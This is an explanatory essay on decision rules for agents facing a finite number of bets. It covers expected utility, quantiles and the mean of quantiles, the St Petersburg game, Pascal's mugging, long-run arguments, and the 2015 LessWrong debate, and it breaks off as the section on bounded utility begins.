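# Mean of quantiles and other decision rules for agents with a finite number of bets

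## Expected utility, quantiles and the problem of very small probabilities

The mean of quantiles is a decision rule that scores each gamble by averaging several evenly spaced quantiles of its probability distribution, such as the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile, and picks the gamble with the highest score. *Mean of quantiles* (Armstrong, 2015) proposes it as a compromise between the mean and the median. That year, writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, discussed it among several possible replacements for expected utility theory, the prevailing account of how to choose rationally under risk.

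Several writers objected to expected utility because real agents face a limited number of bets. People sometimes defend the rule by saying that whoever follows it comes out ahead over a long run of bets. But with a limited number, an agent who maximises an average may give up a great deal for prizes that will almost certainly never arrive. Some of these writers proposed ranking gambles by their median or by an average of quantiles, and one proposed ignoring very small probabilities altogether.

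### Lotteries, value and utility

A lottery, also called a gamble or bet, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a rescue team's plan saves nobody with probability 0.2, 16 people with probability 0.5 and 100 people with probability 0.3. The plan is the lottery {0, 0.2; 16, 0.5; 100, 0.3} in the notation of *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the rivals of expected utility.

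The value of an outcome is how good it is on a scale that the agent settles before any question of risk comes up. Here the scale is the number of lives saved. The expected value of the plan is the average of the values, weighted by their probabilities:

0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 16 + 0.3 × 100 = 38 lives.

Decision theorists today mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, including preferences among lotteries, so it need not be proportional to value. In a classic example, Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man would do well to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper would not. The ticket has an expected value of 10,000 ducats for both, but the pauper would be staking everything he has.

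Suppose the rescue team's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. The three outcomes then have utilities 0, 4 and 10, and the plan's expected utility is 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5. Saving 25 people for certain also has utility 5, so the team is indifferent between that and the plan, and it would rather save 30 people for certain than try the plan. A team that maximised expected value would try the plan instead, because it saves 38 people on average.

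Expected utility depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities of outcomes as well as their order, so any method of assigning utilities has to fix those sizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* has an example in which a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5 and staying dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

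### The distribution function and the median

The distribution function of a lottery, F(x), is the probability that the lottery yields x or less. For the rescue plan it climbs in three steps:

| Lives saved | Probability | Probability of this many or fewer | Utility (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 10 |

The quantile function Q(t) takes a probability t back to an amount, the smallest x such that the lottery yields x or less with probability at least t. For the rescue plan, Q(t) is 0 for every t up to 0.2, then 16 for every t up to 0.7, and 100 above that. The lower quartile Q(0.25) and the median Q(0.5) are therefore both 16, and the upper quartile Q(0.75) is 100. Choosing the smallest amount resolves ties. For example, a coin toss that pays 0 or 100 yields 0 or less with probability exactly 0.5, so its median on this definition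 is 0, whereas a statistics textbook might give the midpoint, 50.

If the plan's best outcome saved a million people instead of 100, the expected value would rise from 38 to 300,008. The median would stay at 16, since the middle of the distribution would not change. The upper quartile would become a million.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its best-known foundation in 1944. They began with an agent's preferences among lotteries and laid down conditions for those preferences to meet. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version there are four:

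- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then the agent finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
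- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then the agent also prefers a chance of A, otherwise C, to the same chance of B, otherwise C. This holds for every C and for every chance above zero.

Most of the later argument depends on the independence axiom. If a rescue team prefers saving 30 people for certain to trying its plan, and its preferences satisfy independence, then it must also prefer "heads, save 30 people; tails, save nobody" to "heads, try the plan; tails, save nobody". The outcome on tails is the same in both options, so it should make no difference to the choice.

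The theorem is that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by their expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. That assignment is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, just as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units.

Continuity lets us derive numerical utilities from the team's preferences. Let saving nobody have utility 0 and saving 100 people have utility 10. Suppose the team can choose between saving 16 people for certain and a lottery that saves 100 with probability p and nobody otherwise. If the team is indifferent when p is 0.4, the utility of saving 16 people is 0.4 × 10 = 4, which matches the square-root utility function used earlier. A team that cared only about the expected number of people saved would be indifferent at p = 0.16, so its utility for saving 16 people would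 be 1.6.

Under the theorem, the agent can therefore decide how much risk to take for the sake of the larger rescue. But anyone who accepts the axioms must rank lotteries in a way that some assignment of utilities can reproduce. Anyone who defends a ranking that doesn't meet this condition has to reject at least one axiom and explain why that is acceptable.

### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

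Two cases have led people to question expected utility. The older is the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in a letter of 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss k, the player receives 2^k dollars. This happens with probability 2^-k, so each k adds 2^-k × 2^k = 1 dollar to the expected value. There is no largest k, so the sum is infinite, and someone who maximizes expected value would prefer the game to any fixed sum of money.

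The quantiles are modest. The median is 2 dollars, since half of all games end on the first toss. Q(0.9) is 16 dollars, Q(0.99) is 128 and Q(0.999) is 1,024. Making the game finite doesn't remove the difficulty. If play stops after 30 tosses, with no prize when all of them are tails, the expected value is 30 dollars, but a player who pays 30 dollars to play loses money about 15 times in 16.

One reply is that money has diminishing utility. If a prize's utility is its logarithm, the game is worth the same to the player as a sure 4 dollars. But this depends on the prizes growing no faster than 2^k dollars. If the prizes are instead 4, 16, 256, 65,536 dollars and so on, each the square of the one before, their logarithms to base 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that the paradox returns when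 the payoffs are in utility itself. An agent always avoids it only if utility has an upper bound or no such game can ever come up.

The second case needs no infinite sums. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is too large to compare with any physical quantity.

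Yudkowsky was worried about reasoners, especially artificial ones, that assign probabilities by Solomonoff induction. This is a formal version of Occam's razor that gives a hypothesis a lower probability when the shortest program that describes it is longer. Because 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, the stranger can add vastly more victims to the threat while lowering its probability only slightly, and the number of victims multiplied by the probability grows without limit.

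Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer and put figures on it. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal gives one chance in 10 quadrillion to the claim that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise. The expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 days against a cost of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Just before the mugger first claims magic powers, Pascal declares that his utility has no upper limit, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good to him as 1,000, and that he has no aversion to risk. Value and utility therefore coincide for him, so he cannot appeal to diminishing utility to refuse the deal. However, every quantile of the deal up to Q(1 − 10^-16) is the loss of one day.

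Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal sensibly objects that he might give one chance in 1,000 to the mugger bringing back 100 livres, but much less to him bringing back 20,000. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the promised good rose, the mugger could not raise the expected value above some fixed amount by promising more. The case is therefore a problem only for an agent whose probabilities fall more slowly.

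### How the 2015 proposals arose

The LessWrong exchange started in the comments on an open thread for 2 to 8 March 2015. A user called Houshalter asked why, given Pascal's mugging, one should not maximise median utility instead of expected utility. Houshalter wrote that maximising expected utility made sense as the number of bets went to infinity, but that this was less obvious for a finite number. Vaniver (2015) disagreed, arguing that von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof holds for a single bet.

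Six months later, on 8 September, Armstrong (2015) analysed the median at length in *Median utility rather than mean?*, prompted by questions from Kaj Sotala, another writer on the forum. Houshalter commented that the idea was already months old and described a way to blend the median with the mean: draw a fixed number of outcomes from the lottery, average them, repeat this indefinitely, and take the median of the averages. With one draw per average, the result is the median, and as the number of draws grows, it approaches the mean. On 9 September, Armstrong credited that comment as the inspiration for his own compromise, the mean of quantiles.

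*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (Sotala, 2015) followed on 16 September. Sotala kept the expectation but left some probabilities out of it. In the first version of his rule, an agent ignores the probability of an event if the event is expected to happen less than once over all the deals of that kind in a lifetime.

In *Against Expected Utility*, posted on 23 September, Houshalter (2015) considered an agent who wants to save as many lives as possible. Houshalter accepted that maximising the expected number saved would beat every other method over infinitely many bets, but objected that nobody faces infinitely many. For a finite number of bets, Houshalter preferred the method that does best most often, and took this to be the median. The agent would choose a policy covering every decision it may face instead of judging each bet separately. Houshalter called the median only a first attempt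 and mentioned Armstrong's mean of quantiles as another candidate.

The first reply was that the post misused the word "utility". The commenter wrote that a utility function only encodes the choices a rational agent would make and has nothing to do with repeated bets. Houshalter answered that "value function" would do just as well. The post's argument was about value in the sense defined above. It assumed that each life saved counts the same, and its question was how an agent with a finite number N of future bets should rank lotteries over the number of lives. An orthodox theorist can accept that assumption and still say that the agent should maximise expected utility, with a utility function that need not be linear in lives. The dispute is therefore about whether a finite N is a reason to abandon expected utility, and what an agent would lose by ranking lotteries in one of the other ways.

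## Does a long run of bets justify maximising expected utility?

The long-run defence of expected utility is that luck tends to even out. An agent who takes the option with the highest expectation may lose any particular bet, but over many bets will almost certainly end up ahead of someone who chooses by another rule. Tomasik (2007), in *Why Maximize Expected Value?*, gives the example of a medical team with 10,000 dollars to ease the deaths of people with an incurable disease. The team can buy 4,900 doses of a drug that always works, or 10,000 doses of a drug that works half the time. The less reliable drug helps 5,000 people on average, and if each dose succeeds or fails independently, there is only about a 2% chance that it will help fewer than 4,900.

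Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The agent will face many bets.
2. The bets are independent, so the result of one does not change the probabilities in another.
3. The bets are of comparable size, so no single bet settles most of the total.
4. Every bet has a finite expected payoff.
5. The payoffs add up, and the agent cares about their sum.
6. Which bets come up does not depend on how earlier bets turned out.

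The conclusion is that an agent who always takes the option with the highest expected payoff is very likely to finish with a larger total than an agent who often chooses differently.

### What the laws of large numbers guarantee

The mathematical part of the argument usually rests on the laws of large numbers. Suppose an agent takes the same bet N times, the repetitions are independent, and each has an expected payoff of μ. By the weak law, the probability that the average payoff per bet is within any given margin of μ, however small, approaches 1 as N grows. By the strong law, the average converges to μ with probability 1.

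Under the weak law, the average is probably close to μ after any given large number of bets, but it could still keep straying from μ, less and less often. The strong law rules this out, except for sequences of results whose combined probability is zero. Those sequences, such as a fair coin landing tails for ever, are still possible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

Both laws also describe a limit, which is a larger problem for an agent with finitely many bets. Schwarz (2018), in *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, notes that they support equally well the absurd rule of minimising expected utility in the first 10^100 decisions and maximising it from then on. In the limit this rule earns the same average as maximising throughout, but nobody will live long enough to start maximising.

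The laws are also about averages, whereas an agent who wants to save lives cares about the total. Suppose the agent makes N independent fair bets that each win or lose 1. The standard deviation, which measures how far a result typically falls from its mean, is 1/√N for the average and √N for the total. As N grows from 100 to a million, the standard deviation of the average falls from 0.1 to 0.001, while that of the total rises from 10 to 1,000.

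In 2022 the philosopher Alexander Pruss constructed an infinite sequence of bets that each have a positive expected payoff, but whose running total falls without limit with probability 1. Bet number n pays 2^n/n with probability 2^-n and otherwise loses 1/(2n). The tenth bet, for example, pays 102.4 with probability 1/1,024 and otherwise loses 0.05, so its expected payoff is about 0.05. An agent who maximises expected payoff accepts every bet in the sequence.

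The winning probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a finite sum, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma the agent will, with probability 1, win only finitely many bets and lose every bet after some point. The losses are 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The average payoff and the average expected payoff both still converge to zero, so the sequence obeys the strong law even though the agent's total eventually falls without limit. The total falls slowly, and an agent who lost every one of the first million bets would be down only about 7.2. The example is therefore more of a problem for the mathematical argument than for anyone with a human lifespan.

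### A version for finite runs

Schwarz tried to repair the argument to cover a finite run of decisions, including decisions that do not resemble each other. Suppose a strategy picks one option in each of N decision problems, yielding utility U_1 in the first, U_2 in the second, and so on, with total T. The mean of T is the sum of the expected utilities of the chosen options. If the problems are independent, the variance of T (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the variances of U_1, ..., U_N.

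The central limit theorem implies that T approximately follows a normal distribution with that mean and variance if no small group of problems accounts for most of the variance. The precise requirement is called Lindeberg's condition. Under some extra assumptions, the Berry-Esseen theorem bounds the error in this approximation for a given N. Schwarz concluded that T is likely to be close to the sum of the expected utilities, so an agent who maximises expected utility in each problem is likely to get the largest total.

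In a December 2022 comment, Pruss objected to Schwarz's claim that the total approaches the sum of the means. The claim is false even for the series of fair bets that win or lose 1. The sum of the means is zero, but after an odd number of bets the total is at least 1 away from zero, and it tends to be further away as the series goes on. The claim is true of averages, but the agent has reason to care about the total. Schwarz accepted the correction and replied that the total is still likely to be close to its mean, and that exact convergence matters little to people with finite lives.

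"Close" has to be relative to something, since the typical distance between the total and its mean grows as √N. The natural comparison is with the gap between two policies. Suppose one policy has an expected payoff that is higher than another's by d per bet, and the difference between their payoffs on each bet has standard deviation s. After N independent bets, the better policy has an expected lead of N × d, and the standard deviation of the lead is s × √N. The lead therefore outgrows the luck. When the expected lead is twice its standard deviation, the normal approximation gives the better policy about a 98% chance of being ahead. This happens at

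N = 4 × (s/d)².

The objection does not refute this form of Schwarz's claim. Pruss himself had suggested that the central limit theorem is a better foundation than the laws of large numbers, because no sequence like his can meet the theorem's conditions.

Pruss's second objection was about whether it can be rational to follow a policy that, over an infinite run, almost surely ends in a loss compared with another. If it is irrational, then maximising expected utility is irrational in Pruss's sequences, because ignoring small probabilities does better there. If it can be rational, it is hard to see why near-certain success in ordinary runs should be a reason to maximise expected utility. Schwarz granted the point. He had only wanted to show that a good decision rule should agree with expected utility where the argument's conditions hold, and he wrote that perhaps one shouldn't always maximise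 it.

### How many bets are enough

With even odds, a fairly small number of bets is enough to make the average result likely to be close to its expected value. Schwarz gives a probability of 0.97 that the proportion of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin lies between 0.4 and 0.6 (the exact figure is 0.965). His textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a bet that costs 40 pence and pays 1 pound if a fair coin lands heads. Someone who buys it every time makes no profit if at most 40% of the tosses land heads. The probability of that is 0.377 after 10 tosses, 0.028 after 100 and less than one in a million after 1,000.

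Convergence is much slower when most of the expected payoff comes from a rare result. Pruss (2011), in *Attitudes to risk and the law of large numbers*, noticed that this is typical of lotteries and insurance, where people often depart from expected utility, but he did not think it justified their choices. Over a few repetitions, a lottery player will probably do even worse than the expected payoff suggests, which is one more reason not to buy tickets.

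The same effect matters for lotteries that are favourable. Imagine a ticket that costs 1 dollar and pays 2/p dollars with probability p. Whatever p is, the expected profit is 1 dollar per ticket, but the number of tickets a buyer needs is very different:

| Chance of winning | Prize in dollars | Chance of being ahead after 1,000 tickets | Tickets needed for about a 98% chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
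| 1 in 2 | 4 | almost 1 | 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 0.93 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.63 | 16,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 million | 0.001 | 16 million |

For small p, the last column is about 16/p. A thousand bets is a long run for the first ticket but a very short one for the last.

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* applies this kind of reasoning to Pascal's mugging. Someone offers to create 10^100 happy lives in exchange for something, and the agent gives the offer a probability of 10^-21 of being genuine. Sotala supposes that the agent can make one such deal every second for 60 years, which comes to about 1.9 billion deals. The expected number that pay off is

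1.9 × 10^9 × 10^-21 = 1.9 × 10^-12,

so the probability that none of them ever pays is about 0.999999999998. To have an even chance of a single success, the agent would have to go on trading for about 22 trillion years.

Most of the premises hold in this example. The deals are all the same size, and the calculation treats them as independent. Each has a finite expected value of 10^79 lives, and lives can be added together. But the premise that the agent faces many bets fails. A run of 1.9 billion would be ample for bets on a coin, but here the agent would need something like 10^21. Adding other people's bets hardly helps. If ten billion people each made one deal per second for 60 years, the chance that any deal would succeed would still be only about 2%.

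Sotala concluded from the calculation that expected utility theory implicitly assumes the agent can repeat the bet often enough for the results to approach the expectation, and that this assumption fails. The long-run argument depends on that assumption, but none of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms involves repetition.

Still, the calculation is a problem for anyone who relies on the long-run argument alone. If an agent should maximise the expectation because doing so will very probably leave it better off, then in Sotala's example the same reason favours refusing, because an agent who pays for every deal will almost certainly get nothing in return. This is a finite counterpart of Pruss's second objection, and Schwarz's remark about finite lives does not answer it.

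### The other premises

Bets are not independent in many ordinary decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of antibiotics, where if one course fails to cure a patient, the next is more likely to fail too, because resistant bacteria may have spread. Even a modest correlation between bets limits how much averaging reduces variation. If every pair of bets has a correlation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 bets varies about as much as the average of ten independent ones, and adding more bets makes almost no difference. Schwarz points out that some versions of the central limit theorem don't require full independence, but they still require the dependence between bets to be weak enough.

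Pascal's mugging probably fits the long-run argument even less well than Sotala's calculation suggests. Much of the doubt about the mugger's offer concerns general facts, such as whether anybody has magic powers. If one such fact decides every deal, the deals succeed or fail together. The probability that none succeeds is then 1 − 10^-21 however many deals the agent makes, and even unlimited deals would not bring the average close to the expectation.

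The premise that the choices are of comparable size excludes runs in which one choice matters far more than the rest. Suppose someone makes 100 independent choices that each gain or lose 1, and one choice that gains or loses 1,000. The small choices can add or subtract at most 100 in total, so the large one determines whether the overall total is positive. Schwarz thinks ruling out such runs is not too unrealistic. That may be true of shopping or routine medical care, but it is less plausible for a whole life, since a career or a marriage can outweigh thousands of smaller choices.

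The expected payoff must be finite because the weak law of large numbers fails for bets with infinite expected payoffs, as Tomasik notes, citing the probability theorist William Feller. In the St Petersburg game, the average winnings tend to keep growing, very slowly, as the number of games increases, instead of settling around a fixed amount.

The difference between value and utility matters for the premise that payoffs add up. Winning 10 million dollars over ten games of roulette is not worth ten times as much as winning 1 million in one game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, because each further million adds less utility. Lives saved do add up if each counts the same, but then the argument supports maximising expected value, which can conflict with maximising expected utility when utility is not proportional to value.

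For example, the rescue team's plan saves 38 people on average, with a standard deviation of about 41, and the alternative saves 30 for certain. The difference in expectation is 8, so by the formula above, the plan has a probability of about 98% of having saved more people than the alternative after about 105 rescues. Yet a team that values each rescue separately by the square root of the number saved would choose the certain 30 every time, and would almost certainly save fewer people in the end.

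An expected utility maximiser can avoid this by applying the utility function to the total. With two rescues ahead, the expected square root of the total number saved is about 7.92 if the team tries the plan both times and 7.75 if it takes the safe option of saving 30 both times. The team therefore prefers to try the plan twice, although for a single rescue it prefers the safe option. Expected utility theory allows an agent to treat a repeated bet differently from a single one, if the agent knows about the repetition and cares about the total.

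The last premise is that the supply of bets does not depend on earlier results. In Schwarz's textbook, an investor receives 100,000 pounds of new money each year and puts it into a startup with a one in five chance of returning ten times the investment. If at least one startup succeeds in ten years, the investor at least breaks even, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. An investor who must instead stake everything left from the previous round will almost certainly be bankrupt by the tenth, an instance of gambler's ruin.

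### Bets that come only once

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that people make some decisions, such as whom to marry or where to live, only a few times, and with different possible outcomes each time. Schwarz's version of the argument partly meets this objection, because it allows different kinds of decisions in the same run. Tomasik makes a similar point about the medical team. Suppose it receives another 51 dollars, enough for 25 doses of the reliable drug or 51 of the less reliable one. For this purchase alone, Tomasik uses a normal approximation to put the chance that the less reliable drug helps fewer people at 44% (the exact figure is about 39%). But the 51 dollars are part of a larger budget, and the team would have spent them on the less reliable drug if it had received them at the start.

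Some imaginable decisions are not part of a long run of bets. Tomasik describes a universe with one inhabitant, who learns that 2 million people will come into existence for an hour of torture and then vanish. The inhabitant can press one of two buttons, once. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of sparing everyone, and the second is certain to spare one person. The first button spares two people in expectation and the second spares one, but there will be no later decisions to even out the luck. Tomasik favours the first button and is willing to accept maximising expected value here as an intuition that needs no further support.

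In the 1980s, psychologists argued about how to choose when a bet is offered only once. Samuelson had earlier described, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), a colleague who turned down an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100 but was willing to take 100 such bets. He used the example to illustrate what he called a fallacy of large numbers. In 1981 Lola Lopes questioned whether long-run reasoning should apply to short-run choices at all. *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run* (Wedell and Böckenholt, 1990) reports that she simulated 100 businesses that each sold the St Petersburg game for 100 dollars. After a million trials each, 90 of the businesses were still in profit, even though the game's infinite expected payout makes selling at that price look ruinous.

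This result is unsurprising because the largest prize in a million games is typically around 2^20 dollars, or about a million, while the business takes in 100 million. The average payout per game grows roughly as the base-2 logarithm of the number of games, so it would reach 100 dollars only after about 2^100 (roughly 10^30) games. Lopes's simulation shows that an expectation can be a poor guide to what will happen even over a million bets. But the game violates the long-run argument's premise that expectations are finite, so the simulation is not evidence against the argument where its premises hold.

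Tversky and Bar-Hillel (1983), in *Risk*, replied in defence of expected utility. One of their arguments was that an agent who looks only at the probability of winning will have intransitive preferences and make absurd choices. Three lotteries show how the intransitivity arises. Each gives its three prizes with equal probability:

- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

If the lotteries are independent, there is a 5/9 chance that A pays more than B, and the same chance that B pays more than C and that C pays more than A. An agent who prefers whichever lottery is likelier to pay more will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such an agent would also make absurd choices, such as taking 10 dollars for certain over a lottery that pays a million dollars with probability 0.49 and 9 dollars otherwise.

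Tversky and Bar-Hillel raised this objection against Lopes, but it also applies to Houshalter's reason for preferring the median, which is that it does best most often. The medians of the three lotteries are 4, 6 and 5, so the median rule ranks B first, although A beats B more often than not. The rule is at least transitive, since it gives every lottery a number, but someone who defends it needs a reason other than that it wins most comparisons. *When time is of the essence* (Lopes, 1996) later defended rules based on probabilities for a narrower purpose, choices in which the agent has an aspiration level, an amount it hopes to reach.

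### Experiments on single and repeated gambles

Experimenters have tested whether people treat single and repeated gambles differently. In *Violation of utility theory in unique and repeated gambles*, Keren and Wagenaar (1987) took up the debate Lopes had started and studied a well-known violation of the independence axiom. In a version that later researchers used, many people prefer 60 dollars for certain to an 80% chance of 100 dollars, but prefer a 20% chance of 100 dollars to a 25% chance of 60. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so an agent whose preferences satisfy independence must choose the same prize in both pairs.

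Keren and Wagenaar gave different participants different problems. In their first study, the safer gamble had a 99% chance of paying, and participants considered playing the gambles either once or ten times. In the second, both gambles in one pair had low probabilities, and participants considered playing either once or 100 times. Payoffs were reduced in proportion to the number of plays, so that repetition did not make the stakes larger. The usual violations appeared for single plays and disappeared for repeated ones. Keren and Wagenaar concluded that violations found with unique gambles may not carry over to repeated gambles.

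Wedell and Böckenholt found a weaker effect for a different inconsistency. People often choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but ask a higher price for the second when selling it. Among pairs they priced differently, 55 students did this in about half when they imagined playing once and in 29% when they imagined playing ten times.

The results for independence have not held up well. DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016), in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, ran seven studies with 2,391 participants, and violations of independence usually remained when people considered 10 or 100 plays. Inattention does not seem to explain this. DeKay and colleagues report in their supplement that many participants in the sixth study could not say afterwards how many times they would have played the gamble, but that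 the violations were about as large among those who answered correctly.

These experiments are weak evidence about how people ought to choose. Even if everyone followed the expectation for repeated gambles and ignored it for single ones, they could be mistaken about the single gambles or right to treat the two cases differently. But the experiments do make it harder to claim that people naturally obey expected utility theory once they think about the long run.

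### Whether expected utility needs the long run

Papineau (2008) argued that the long run has no bearing on a single bet. He considered a game that costs 2 dollars and pays 6 dollars if a die lands on six. The average payout is 1 dollar, so the player would probably lose money over many games. Papineau replied that if someone doubts that a low probability of success is a reason to avoid a single game, it does not help to cite the even lower probability of success over many games. Infinitely many games do not help either, because winning sequences are still possible, even though they have probability zero. He also imagined a person who needs money now and does not care about tomorrow. It is rational for that person to bet with the odds, but no argument about the long run could persuade them to.

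Papineau concluded that betting with the odds is a basic principle of rationality that has no further justification. His criticism of the long-run argument as a foundation is convincing, since the argument assumes that an agent should want what is very probably better. But his own principle is less specific than maximising expected utility. Someone who ranks bets by their median also uses probabilities to choose, and would also refuse the game, because the median result is a loss of 2 dollars. If the prize were 18 dollars, the average payout would be 3 dollars and the two rules would disagree. Papineau's principle could settle that case only if it were specifically about expectations, and anyone attracted to the median would ask for a justification of that restriction.

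A long run of bets supports maximising expected utility if payoffs are additive and the other premises hold. The number of bets needed depends on how lopsided the bets are. It is a separate claim that only a long run supports maximising expected utility. The critics of 2015 need both claims to conclude from N being finite that an agent has no reason to maximise expected utility.

Orthodox theorists do not accept the second claim. In *Additional tests of utility theory under unique and repeated conditions*, Keren (1991) calls independence from long-run considerations a fundamental postulate of utility theory, and Vaniver relied on the same point in replying to Houshalter. Sotala's 1.9 billion deals therefore remove one possible reason for paying the mugger, but an agent who accepts the axioms and whose utility is proportional to the number of happy lives still has a reason to pay.

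## Arguments for expected utility that need no repetition

Anyone who accepts the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms has as good a reason to maximise expected utility for a single bet as for a million. When a commenter under *Against Expected Utility* asked which axiom the post rejected, Houshalter named independence. Defenders of that axiom often argue that a trader can lead anyone who violates it through a series of exchanges to a certain loss. Houshalter answered that this cannot happen to an agent who chooses one policy for all its decisions. Most of the argument in the comments was about what "utility" means, and how much the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem justifies depends on that meaning.

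### What utility measures

VincentYu was the first commenter to accuse Houshalter of misusing the word. AlexMennen developed the objection in the comments on Armstrong's post about the mean of quantiles. Houshalter had written there that 1,000 deaths seem objectively 1,000 times as bad as one, and asked whether this meant paying the mugger. AlexMennen said no, because the bets an agent would accept determine its utility function, and the agent therefore cannot use that function to decide which bets to accept.

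AlexMennen's example is an agent who thinks that the goodness of an outcome is proportional to the number n of happy people in it, but who ranks lotteries by the expected value of f(n), where f is an increasing function such as the arctangent. This agent satisfies all the axioms. Since arctan(1) is π/4 and the arctangent never reaches π/2, the agent would rather create one happy person for certain than take an even chance of creating any number, however large, even though it thinks a million happy people are a million times as good as one. With a function such as f(n) = arctan(n/10⁹), f(n) would be almost proportional to n for ordinary numbers of people.

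Houshalter replied that we can measure value without any bets. Someone who would always give up two servings of chocolate ice cream for one of vanilla values vanilla twice as much, and can then look for a decision procedure that maximizes this value. The other side objected that a person might want vanilla twice as much even if nobody could eat more than one serving, which would make the trade impossible.

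Measurement theory supports Houshalter here, at least for goods that people can trade off against each other. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, describes the conditions for two components, such as the lives saved in each of two valleys. Suppose an agent can rank all the combinations, and its ranking of results in the first valley never depends on what happens in the second. Given some more technical conditions, each result in each valley can be assigned a number so that the agent ranks combinations by the sum of their numbers. These numbers are unique except for the choice of zero points and a common unit, and finding them requires no lotteries.

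Some moral views don't allow such trade-offs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, even to save more innocent people. It is unclear how this person should evaluate an action with a tiny risk of killing someone. Houshalter's agent doesn't have this problem because it counts every life equally.

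Houshalter was right that value can have its own scale, but as AlexMennen pointed out, that scale does not determine which bets to take. Houshalter came close to saying this too, by suggesting that an agent has two functions, one that gives a value to each outcome and another that gives a number to each probability distribution over values. By the theorem, if the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the second function must rank distributions by the average of f(value) for some f. The median is not an average of this kind, so the remaining disagreement is about the independence axiom.

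Tarsney distinguishes two views that are both called expected utility theory. Primitive expectationalism requires agents to maximise the expectation of values they have fixed independently of risk, which for Houshalter's agent means the expected number of lives saved. Its standard defence is the long-run argument, which according to Tarsney is generally agreed to fail. Axiomatic expectationalism requires agents only to maximise the expectation of some increasing function of lives saved. Houshalter's objection about finite horizons succeeds only against primitive expectationalism.

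Axiomatic expectationalism is very permissive. Tarsney points out that, in a single choice between two options, an agent can choose either without violating the axioms unless the other stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every amount, it is at least as likely to yield that amount or more, and for some amount it is more likely to do so. The agent can therefore refuse the mugger. It can also prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000, which Tarsney thinks a complete theory of choice should rule out.

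The axioms are more restrictive when applied to several choices together. If the agent prefers the 51% chance of saving 10, its utility for saving 1,000 must be less than 1.02 times its utility for saving 10. It must then prefer saving 10 people for certain to a 98% chance of saving 1,000. Few people would accept both preferences, but the axioms don't determine which one the agent should give up.

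Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, agrees that the usual arguments for maximising expected moral value do not favour it over risk-averse alternatives. Zhao instead argues that all but the most risk-averse agents, looking at a large series of decisions, would want to maximise expected value consistently. This argument also relies on there being many decisions, so a different one is needed to justify maximising the expected number of lives saved in a single choice.

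The alternatives to expected utility also differ in the kind of scale they require. As Houshalter noted, the median requires only an ordering of outcomes. The mean of quantiles averages amounts, so it requires numerical values. These cannot sensibly be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which already include the agent's attitude to risk, so the rule's defenders have to rely on a scale of value like Houshalter's.

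### Bounded utility

If the agent is free to choose f, the obvious way to stop the mugger is to give it an upper limit. Suppose the utility of saving n lives is

u(n) = B × (1 − e^(−n/B)).

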